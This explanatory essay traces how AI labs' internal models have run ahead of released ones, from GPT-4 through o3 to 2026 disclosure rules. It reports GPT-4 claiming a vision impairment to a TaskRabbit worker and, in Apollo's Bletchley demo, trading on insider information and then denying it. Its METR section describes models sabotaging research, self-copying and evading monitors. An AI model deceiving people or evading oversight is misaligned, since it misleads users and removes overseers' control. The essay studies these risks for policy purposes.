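Most people remember an anecdote from the same tests rather than that finding. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. ARC later explained that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and carried out steps the model could not, so GPT-4 had acted less independently than it first appeared. OpenAI presented the episode as an illustration and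 warned that it had picked the examples in the card by hand. Anyone who heard only the anecdote would probably have guessed that GPT-4 passed ARC's test.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Microsoft researchers began working with an early version of GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022. One of them, Sébastien Bubeck, recalls on Microsoft's *AI Frontiers* podcast that they started with mathematical puzzles and poetry. After each good answer, they wondered whether the model had found something like it on the internet. He and thirteen colleagues designed their study around that doubt and published it on 22 March 2023 as *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*.

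"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" assumed that GPT-4 might have seen every existing benchmark during training, so high scores on those would prove little. The researchers instead invented tasks that nobody was likely to have written down, then varied them to see whether the model could do more than repeat a pattern. They described this approach as closer to psychology than to standard machine learning practice.

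In the best-known task, Bubeck, whose small daughter loved unicorns, asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in scientific papers. The model had learned from text, so it had to turn descriptions of unicorns into coordinates for ovals and triangles. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The researchers then deleted the code for the horn, altered the rest, and asked the model to put the horn back. It did so in the right place, which copying an existing drawing would not explain.

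In another test they asked for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top. ChatGPT's answer involved balancing eggs on the nail. The paper also reports failures. When asked to add two products of single-digit numbers, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time if it answered immediately, but nearly always right if told to write out the steps.

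"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early and incomplete version of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, called the paper a "fan fiction novella". Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the New York Times that big companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

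Sap and others also objected on scientific grounds, because nobody outside the two companies could run the model that the paper describes. OpenAI had changed it before release, and Microsoft said that the public version was less capable. Gary Marcus, who had struggled to get access to GPT-3, added that without the training data no reader could check whether the tasks were new. The paper also mostly shows single outputs, so readers can't tell how typical the impressive ones were.

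The authors had already conceded much of this. They called their approach subjective and informal, said it might not meet rigorous scientific standards, and warned that the released model could give different answers. They defended it as a necessary first step in evaluating a system that ordinary tests could no longer measure.

By the time the paper came out, anyone willing to pay $20 a month could try the stacking problem on the released GPT-4 and easily confirm the broad finding that it was much better than ChatGPT at unfamiliar problems. Claims specific to the early version were harder to confirm. Bubeck said in a talk that spring that the unicorn drawings got worse as OpenAI trained the model for safety, so the test that had impressed him most was one of the hardest to repeat. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" used a definition of intelligence that includes planning and learning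 from experience, and reported that GPT-4 planned badly and did not learn from experience, so whether its other abilities amounted to "sparks" of AGI was a matter of opinion that no experiment could settle.

### Altman in Washington

Altman began visiting Congress weeks after ChatGPT's release. According to The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023), he previewed GPT-4 in January at an off-the-record breakfast organised by the Aspen Institute. The newspaper does not specify whether he ran the model or only described it. This is the only reported preview of GPT-4 for members of Congress before its release.

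Semafor's *ChatGPT creator Sam Altman visits Washington to meet lawmakers* (2023) reported that ChatGPT was already a topic of conversation in Congress that January, and described the speed with which this had happened as remarkable. Altman was correcting misconceptions about the product and telling policymakers that OpenAI was on the path to AGI. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, had by then called for a dedicated AI agency in a newspaper essay.

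Lieu also co-hosted the dinner on 15 May at which Altman spoke to about sixty members of the House. Altman asked ChatGPT to write a bill naming a post office after Lieu, and then a speech for Mike Johnson, the Republican co-host, to introduce the bill. "It kind of also freaked us out," Johnson told CNBC (2023). In a CNN report republished by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, an unnamed person in the room said that members were "riveted".

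The demonstration didn't require private access, since any of the sixty could have typed the same requests at home for free at any time in the previous five months. At the dinner, the head of the company also answered questions for two hours in front of their colleagues. This lends some support to OpenAI's argument for early public release, that people take a technology seriously once they can use it, although many of these officials apparently still needed someone to show it to them.

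The members drew different lessons from the evening. Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, heard that AI would do "tasks, not jobs", and thought the conversation helped refute some of the hype. The next morning Altman told a Senate hearing that AI might "entirely automate away some jobs", and in March he had told Lieu that it could shrink the working week from five days to one. These statements can be consistent if they refer to different dates, or if some describe the current product and others describe AI in general. But a legislator who heard only one of them would have had a poor idea of what Altman expected.

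By June Altman had discussed AI with at least a hundred members of Congress. Senator Josh Hawley warned against praising OpenAI too much. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out that the licensing Altman proposed could favour established firms like OpenAI, and said he was "not only an expert, he's a stakeholder". Congress passed no law on frontier models that year.

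### Geoffrey Hinton and the pause letter

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google at the start of May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, but he no longer did. Many other researchers brought their forecasts forward around the same time. Longview Investigations, in a podcast with Hinton and fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio, dates their alarm to the months after ChatGPT's release.

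Private access probably mattered in Hinton's case too. He has said that PaLM, a Google model that the public could not use in 2022, impressed him by explaining why jokes were funny. He was also impressed by how much GPT-4 knew, which anyone could test. But the argument he has stressed most does not depend on any particular model. Thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them all by exchanging weights, which brains cannot do. Hinton reached this idea while trying to design low-power computers that worked more like brains. Nobody, perhaps not even Hinton, can determine how far his views would have shifted without the chatbots.

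The link to early access is easier to trace in the open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It is dated 22 March, the same day as the Microsoft paper, and cites that paper and OpenAI's technical report as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio and Elon Musk.

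A claim based on private access thus became part of the case for a pause. It seems unlikely to have been essential, since the signatories had been able to use ChatGPT for almost four months and GPT-4 for a week or more, and several had warned about advanced AI for years. No major laboratory announced a pause in response. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

### Executive order and summit

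Some of the quickest official action came from governments that OpenAI had not courted. At the end of March, Italy's data-protection authority ordered a temporary halt to ChatGPT in the country because of how it handled personal data. Although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, the country's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April and had final rules in force by mid-August. Neither regulator needed a preview of GPT-4 to act, because both were dealing with products already in public use, which is also why their measures were mostly about privacy and content.

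The American and British responses focused more on models that did not exist yet. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release and about seven and a half months after GPT-4's. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share their safety test results. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that, so the rule would not have covered it. The order did not let officials run their own tests or block a release, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

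Public accounts of what drew Biden's attention to AI mention no unreleased systems. A White House official told Reuters in May that Biden had experimented with ChatGPT. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, heard cloned voices, and watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with an AI villain. Company leaders met officials repeatedly, but there is no record of whether anyone showed an unreleased system in those meetings. In July, seven companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders test their models before release.

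In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. On 24 May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two weeks later he announced an international summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the companies' warnings influenced the government, though it was already setting up the taskforce when they met. The joint statement after the meeting discussed risks but did not indicate that Sunak had seen a new model.

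The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The taskforce had prepared short demonstrations for the delegates on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In the demonstration that got the most press coverage, Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader for an imaginary company in financial trouble. The model received a tip about a merger and a warning that trading on such tips was unacceptable. It bought the shares, and when its manager asked, it denied using inside information.

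Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, told the BBC that his team had to search a little to find a scenario like this, and that this somewhat reassured him. The delegates therefore saw a selected case. Apollo also ran the scenario many times and published how often GPT-4 made the trade and denied it, so outsiders could learn that the behaviour was frequent in this setting and that the setting was unusual. GPT-4 had been on sale for more than seven months by then, and anyone with an account could try to reproduce the result.

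Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley acknowledging that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. Leading companies agreed in principle to let governments test new models before release.

The timing of all these measures fits the public release of ChatGPT much better than any private demonstration. Early access may have influenced their content more than their timing. OpenAI and ARC had raised pre-release testing and loss of control when describing their work on GPT-4, and both subjects were prominent at Bletchley but nearly absent from the Italian order. However, British and American officials could have learned about both from the system card, or from researchers who had been writing about them for a decade.

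### The reports about Q*

On 16 November 2023 Altman told a summit in San Francisco that he had been in the room four times when OpenAI pushed forward "the frontier of discovery", most recently in the previous couple of weeks. The next day the board dismissed him, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

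The board had explained little, so people guessed at its reasons. Fortune (2023) described Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen publicly wondering what had frightened Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped to remove Altman. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) then seemed to supply the answer. Citing two unnamed people, it described a letter from staff about a discovery that could threaten humanity, and a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) contradicted it, also citing two unnamed people.

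| Claim | Who made it | How far anyone confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff wrote to the board about a dangerous discovery | Two unnamed people, to Reuters | Reuters could not see the letter; The Messenger's sources said the board never got one and that it might not exist |
| OpenAI had a project called Q* | One unnamed person, who cited an internal message | OpenAI said the message had only alerted staff to media stories; Altman later called the report "an unfortunate leak" |
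| Q* could solve grade-school mathematics | The same unnamed person | Reuters could not verify it |
| The letter was one of several reasons for the dismissal | Two unnamed people, to Reuters | Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said the events had nothing to do with safety |

Altman and Murati commented in an interview after his return, and BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?* took their comments as a partial confirmation. A leak normally involves something real, but Altman's phrase leaves open which parts of the story were accurate and does not address danger.

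The reported ability was also less startling than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had reported in March that GPT-4, which was already released, scored 92% on a standard set of grade-school word problems. If Q* was important, it must have been because of how it reached its answers or how fast it was improving. The person who spoke to Reuters said that success on such tests had made researchers very optimistic, which is a forecast about a later system.

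Later evidence points to a different cause for the dismissal. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, taken in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. At the trial in May 2026, he testified that he had spent months collecting evidence against Altman (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever's concerns about Altman's leadership went back about a year, so a discovery made in November could not have started them. Directors and executives testified about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Murati said Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*),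 though she had wanted him to stay.

Some of those grievances were about who was told what before a release. In *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Hetzner (2024) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, said the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" at the lack of communication. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety board shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner later found it had approved only one.

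Labenz, the volunteer tester, says he was worried by what he saw in GPT-4. In late 2022 he contacted a member of OpenAI's board, which had the authority to stop a release, and found that this director had not tried the model. He says OpenAI then removed him from the testing programme. This is his account alone, but it fits Toner's and Zilis's.

Q* seems to have been a real line of research. Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry. In September 2024 the company released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and several news outlets identified it as the result of that research. If they were right, the researchers' optimism about mathematics was justified within ten months. No evidence has emerged that what OpenAI had in November 2023 threatened humanity.

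## 2024 to early 2026: the gap between internal and released models becomes a policy question

OpenAI first showed o3, the successor to o1, in the last of a series of twelve livestreams on 20 December 2024, nearly four months before it released a model of that name. Altman and Mark Chen, who led OpenAI's research, appeared with ARC Prize, which had tested the model on the non-profit's own puzzles. OpenAI also opened o3 to outside researchers for safety testing that day, as Willison noted while watching.

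Each puzzle in the test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but language models had done very badly on them. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 tasks that it had kept off the internet and counted every failure. The best-known result of the livestream therefore came from an outside evaluator, although OpenAI chose how much computing power the test would use.

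The model scored 75.7% with six tries at each task and 87.5% with 1,024. It had to choose an answer without knowing which tries were right, so the scores don't simply count the tasks where at least one try was correct. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per try, so the larger run used roughly 170 times as much computing power, for more tries rather than longer ones, to raise the score by about 12 points. At the prices ARC Prize later assigned, the smaller run cost $26 a task and the larger one $4,560, compared with the roughly $5 a task ARC Prize had paid people.

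François Chollet, who designed the test, wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities" would need updating. He said he didn't think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. He predicted that it might score below 30% on a harder version of the test.

### What OpenAI released in April

The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 did much worse on both of the tests that had drawn the most attention.

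| Test | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, moderate computing | 75.7% | 41% on the low setting, 53% on medium |
| ARC-AGI-1, heavy computing | 87.5% | No reliable score |
| FrontierMath | 25.2%, measured by OpenAI | About 10%, measured by Epoch AI |

The released model returned answers to 93 of the 100 ARC tasks on the medium setting, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%, well short of the preview's. On the high setting, the model answered 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, but ARC Prize left that figure off its leaderboard because answers to the easier tasks tended to come back first. The low and medium settings both scored under 3% on the harder version of the test, which was worse than Chollet had warned.

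ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model from the preview, accepted images as input and was tuned for chat and other products. It also had less computing power to use on each answer. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzles that ARC Prize publishes for practice, but said it had not trained the released model directly on them. Training on those puzzles is allowed, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of the preview without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in score came from the lack of this training and how much from the reduced computing power.

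Gary Marcus, the sceptic who had struggled to get access to GPT-3, took the drop as evidence against the December showing. *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate* quotes Mike Knoop of ARC Prize, who said his team had used up a test budget of more than $50,000 on the high setting and got results for fewer than half the tasks. Marcus also thought the best stable score was close to what a laboratory at MIT had achieved the month before the preview. He was right that customers could not buy the system they had heard about. But ARC Prize had run the December test itself and stood by the result, so the failure to repeat it in April is better evidence about the product than about the preview.

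### FrontierMath and its owner

The research institute Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. No earlier model had solved more than 2% of them. OpenAI ran the December test itself, and the technology site The Decoder reported the score as 25.2%. The released o3 scored closer to 10% when Epoch tested it, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). The smaller o4-mini, released the same day, scored 15% to 19%.

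Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code and check its work. The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in December and 290 in April.

Part of the drop must have come from the model, the computing power or the scaffold, because the change of problems can't explain all of it. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 were solved. If nearly all of those 180 carried over into the larger set, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored about 15%.

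OpenAI's relationship with Epoch gave outsiders another reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still completing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about the funding. Fortune (2025) called the episode "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

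Because OpenAI had access to the solutions, readers had to take the company's word for its December score, whereas ARC Prize could vouch for its own result. The access doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions. In June 2026 Epoch AI announced that it had found errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores come from the uncorrected version, so neither is exact.

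By November 2025 the public could use a model that beat the preview's score. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 38% on Epoch's 290 problems, although by then Epoch let models use up to ten times as much text. The preview overstated the performance customers would get in April 2025, but fairly indicated what they would have within a year.

### Warnings that outsiders could not check

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had already complained, in an open letter published on 4 June 2024, that the public learned too little about unreleased systems. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI all signed anonymously.

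In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their safeguards worked and how large the risks were. They said the companies had only weak duties to share this with governments and none to share it with the public, while confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from legal activity.

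The letter asked companies for four promises:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics financially
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support open criticism as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against employees who make confidential information public after other routes have failed

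The signatories did not describe any unreleased model or test result, but they were well placed to know that information was missing. Altman partly confirmed their complaint about silence. According to The Decoder, he later said that in May OpenAI had dropped terms that required employees to keep quiet and let the company cancel stock options it had already granted. The letter's broader claim, that AI could lead to human extinction, was a judgement readers could weigh without inside access. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. OpenAI pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee, though The Decoder noted that Altman sat on the committee.

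That summer, according to The Information's *OpenAI Shows 'Strawberry' AI to the Feds and Uses It to Develop 'Orion'* (2024), OpenAI demonstrated Strawberry, the project once called Q*, to American national security officials. The report relied on one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the meetings. If that person was right, some officials saw the technology weeks or months before OpenAI released o1 in September. But a demonstration would have shown them only what OpenAI chose to run. McKay, in *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials*, connected the meetings with OpenAI's recent promise to give the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to its next frontier model before release. Under that arrangement, the institute could run its own tests.

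OpenAI was also reportedly using Strawberry to develop another model, Orion, while the public had no access to Strawberry.

In March 2025 Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the administration had been laying the groundwork for something it expected to arrive after it left office. In the episode, titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", Klein spoke of a period of two to three years. Marcus agreed in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was much too certain that it was close.

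The word "knows" in the title is too strong for a forecast. Buchanan's account is good evidence that senior officials took the possibility seriously enough to plan for it. It isn't evidence about unreleased models, because he didn't say which systems officials tested or how they performed. The Strawberry meetings, held during Biden's presidency, may have influenced officials' views, but this is a guess.

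### Measuring the gap

A simple way to measure the gap between internal and released models is to count the days between a company's first known use of a model and its public release.

| Model | Earliest known internal use | Public release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | 14 March 2023 | About seven months |
| o3 | By 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, as a different version | Nearly four months or more |
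| OpenAI's 2025 mathematics-olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 | No confirmed date for a release at that level | "Several months", by OpenAI's forecast |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least six weeks before its announcement in April 2026 | None at the announcement; only approved users had access | More than six weeks |

The figures for the last three models are minimums, because each model may have existed before its earliest known date. The six-week figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues), which describes weeks or months of internal use as normal for a company's most advanced models.

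The olympiad model shows how hard such dates are to establish. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top high-school mathematicians. It earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. According to the announcement, which Willison preserved, three former medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. The problems were new, so the model could not have memorised published solutions. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and outsiders could not rerun it.

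Alexander Wei, who led the work, said OpenAI did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Jackson noted in *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* that independent testers would have to wait. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Wei's colleague Jerry Tworek thought a release was possible by the end of the year and said the model had received very little training specific to the contest.

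OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August but held back the olympiad model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes this as part of a growing pattern in which companies hold systems well ahead of anything the public can use. A company's newest public model can therefore be a poor guide to its best internal one, even in the week of a big launch.

#### From months to capability

The same delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose that this length doubles every d months. If it is H today, then after t months it will be

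H × 2^(t/d).

If a company releases each model L months after it starts using it, its staff have today what the public will have in L months. Their model can therefore handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every four months (d = 4), insiders with a six-week lead have a model that can manage tasks about 1.3 times as long as the best public model can. With a seven-month lead the factor is about 3.4, so if the best public model could manage two-hour tasks, theirs could manage tasks of nearly seven hours.

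METR's first published estimate of d, in 2025, was about seven months, and later estimates for recent models were closer to four. The answer depends heavily on which estimate is right.

| Lag | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Four months | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Seven months | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

If progress speeds up, a company can release its models sooner without reducing its lead in capability. A four-month delay when capability doubles every four months gives insiders the same twofold lead as a seven-month delay when it doubles every seven.

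The formula assumes smooth progress, but models arrive in steps. Insiders have almost no lead when their company releases its best model, then gain a large one when they start using its successor. A jump in one field, such as the leap in hacking ability that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview, can also far exceed the general trend.

The formula also assumes that the public eventually gets the same model, which did not happen with o3. The December version used more computing power per answer than the released one, so comparing dates alone can understate the lead. Dates can also overstate it, because people inside a company may be working with an unfinished model that is worse than the version it later sells. A model that can handle tasks three times as long is not necessarily three times as useful or dangerous, since handling tasks an hour longer may change nothing in one job and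 make the whole job possible in another.

### Why testing before release can come too late

Most safety policies at the time concentrated on testing a model before its public release. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected that this approach was borrowed from consumer goods. A manufacturer crash-tests a car before selling it because the car mainly endangers the people who will use it, but a powerful AI model can endanger outsiders while it is still inside the company.

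METR describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the weights and use the model without any of the company's restrictions. Employees could secretly misuse the model while nobody outside the company knows what it can do. The model could also pursue goals its developers never intended, possibly during training, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. A test in the week before launch would come after months of exposure to all three risks.

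Theft is the hardest of these risks to end. A company can stop both the public and its own staff from using a model, but someone can steal the weights as long as they exist, even if nobody is running the model. METR therefore wants companies to secure their weights before they build something more powerful, and to avoid training models that their safeguards could not handle.

METR also asks companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before many employees use it. It wants them to monitor internal use and to publish how they decide whether to build larger models. It does not ask them to publish everything, since some details would help attackers. It still considers testing before release necessary.

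METR's argument is somewhat more credible because METR itself had mostly done the kind of testing it now called insufficient. But its post explained how harm could occur and cited no case in which it had. A few hundred identifiable employees on monitored computers may well pose less danger than millions of anonymous users. Early results also may not hold for the finished model, which was a problem with ARC's test of GPT-4, so METR's proposal requires several rounds of testing, which costs more.

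Outside testers would also need earlier access. A tester who gets a model a week before launch cannot report on the months when staff were already using it, unless the company shares its records from that time.

### Three gaps in regulation

Kwon and Casper examined the European Union's rules, two US state laws and a US federal bill to see how far the law had caught up by January 2026, and found three gaps.

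#### Which uses count

Legislators usually tie a company's duties to "deploying" a model or putting it on the market. A model that researchers use every day to build its successor is still part of research, but the company also depends on it for real work. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. The bill would ban companies that had not complied from deploying models, but the ban would not cover models used only inside the company.

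California and New York both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively." Daily use by five hundred engineers would presumably count, but five researchers running the model around the clock on the company's most important project might not, even though their use could be riskier.

The European rules may reach further, because the AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". It exempts systems built only for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial model development would not qualify. They also point to a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model counts as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most internal models with access to tools would then fall under the rules.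 But the limits of these provisions are untested.

#### Models that keep changing

The second gap arises because product rules are designed for a finished version that a regulator can assess. A company that sells a model has to keep it fairly stable, or its customers' software will break. Internally, the company can retrain a model every day, connect it to new tools and make several variants.

Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily through February. By March the model's abilities may be very different, even though no single change was large enough to require a new report. The company itself decides which changes are large enough, under both the state laws and the European code. If the length of task a developer's best model can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between one quarterly report and the next.

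#### What regulators cannot see

Regulators also have trouble finding out which models exist. Under the federal bill, officials could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. They lack the information that shows whether a company falls under the law. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with drugs, where companies must submit trial plans before they start testing.

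### What companies now have to report

Two US state laws and a European code now mention internal use of AI models. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed in December and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies to companies that have signed it.

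| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for managing risk | Must cover catastrophic risks from internal use | Same | Must cover the model's whole life, including development |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summary of internal-use risks every quarter | Same | Detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report even if the company never releases the model |

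Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also consider in their risk management plans whether a model might get round human oversight while the company is using it. However, they still only have to publish reports when they release a model.

New York requires large developers to register with the state and renew the registration every two years, so officials will at least know whom to ask. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a danger. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on what the company has done about their concerns. This resembles part of what the 2024 letter requested, though the letter sought protection for a wider group of staff. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection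 in New York's law.

A company can also release a model before the state receives any quarterly summary that covers it. A quarter lasts about thirteen weeks, so if a company starts using a model internally at a random point in the quarter and releases it six weeks later, there is about a 54% chance that no report falls due before release. With seven months of internal use before release, at least two reports would fall due.

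Those reports would still be summaries. The states do not receive the underlying test results, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what the company wrote. In Europe, according to Kwon and Casper, while a model stays internal, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. The detailed report comes when the model goes on the market. If courts accept the broad reading of the AI Act's preamble, a model could count as on the market much earlier than its public release, but developers have little reason to adopt that reading voluntarily.

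Maheshwari and colleagues are more optimistic, reading all three sets of rules as already requiring reports on the risks of internal use. They propose a single format that would satisfy all three. Whenever a developer started using a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would have to write a report arguing that the model was safe to use. Tying reports to new models rather than a fixed schedule would solve the six-week problem if developers were honest about what counts as substantially more capable.

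### What researchers want companies to disclose

None of these rules specifies in much detail what a company should disclose about its internal models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what to disclose. Most researchers call a model internally deployed if only its developer can use it. The paper's definition includes any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining its main systems, even if customers can use it too. For example, a public model with permission to change the next model's training data would count.

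On capability, they want to know how an internal model relates to those on sale, how it scores on a few tests of AI research and programming, and what share of the company's computing power goes to running it. The share matters because, as o3 showed, the same kind of model can perform much better with more computing power for each answer. A large shift of computing power towards internal use could also be an early sign that a company is automating its research.

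They also want companies to say which tasks the models do, whether the models work for seconds or days without a person stepping in, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Test scores don't measure any of these things. A fairly weak model that can change its successor's training without review may be riskier than a stronger model if a person reviews every change the stronger one makes.

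The rest of the list covers safeguards and the company's own rules. Developers would say how they monitor internal models, whether anyone has tried to fool the monitors, who has access and which uses they forbid. They would publish test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

Companies have some good reasons to resist disclosure. A rival could learn from the computing figures that a new model was coming, and might speed up its own work. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misbehaving model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or to outside experts who have signed confidentiality agreements. They admit that this would not spare a company embarrassment if a regulator disliked what it found.

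Some companies have already disclosed such information when it suited them. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was widely used inside the company late in its development, and that staff who used it reported becoming about four times as productive on average. This is useful, but the company chose what to measure and when to publish it. If companies had to report regularly, they would also publish figures in quarters when the news was dull or unwelcome.

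Outside evaluators can check more when a company gives them access to its internal systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, an early example of the work that embedded evaluators would later do, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Kwon and Casper's other suggestions include requiring companies to keep records that an inspector could read and basing duties on what a model does rather than on whether its developer calls the work research. Under the second suggestion, officials would still need the developer to tell them what the model does. A limit based on total computing use would be easier to verify, but it could catch harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. Penalties would not solve this either, because officials can punish only the violations they discover, and they may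 learn of a violation involving a purely internal model only from an employee.

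## April and May 2026: Claude Mythos Preview and the governments' reaction

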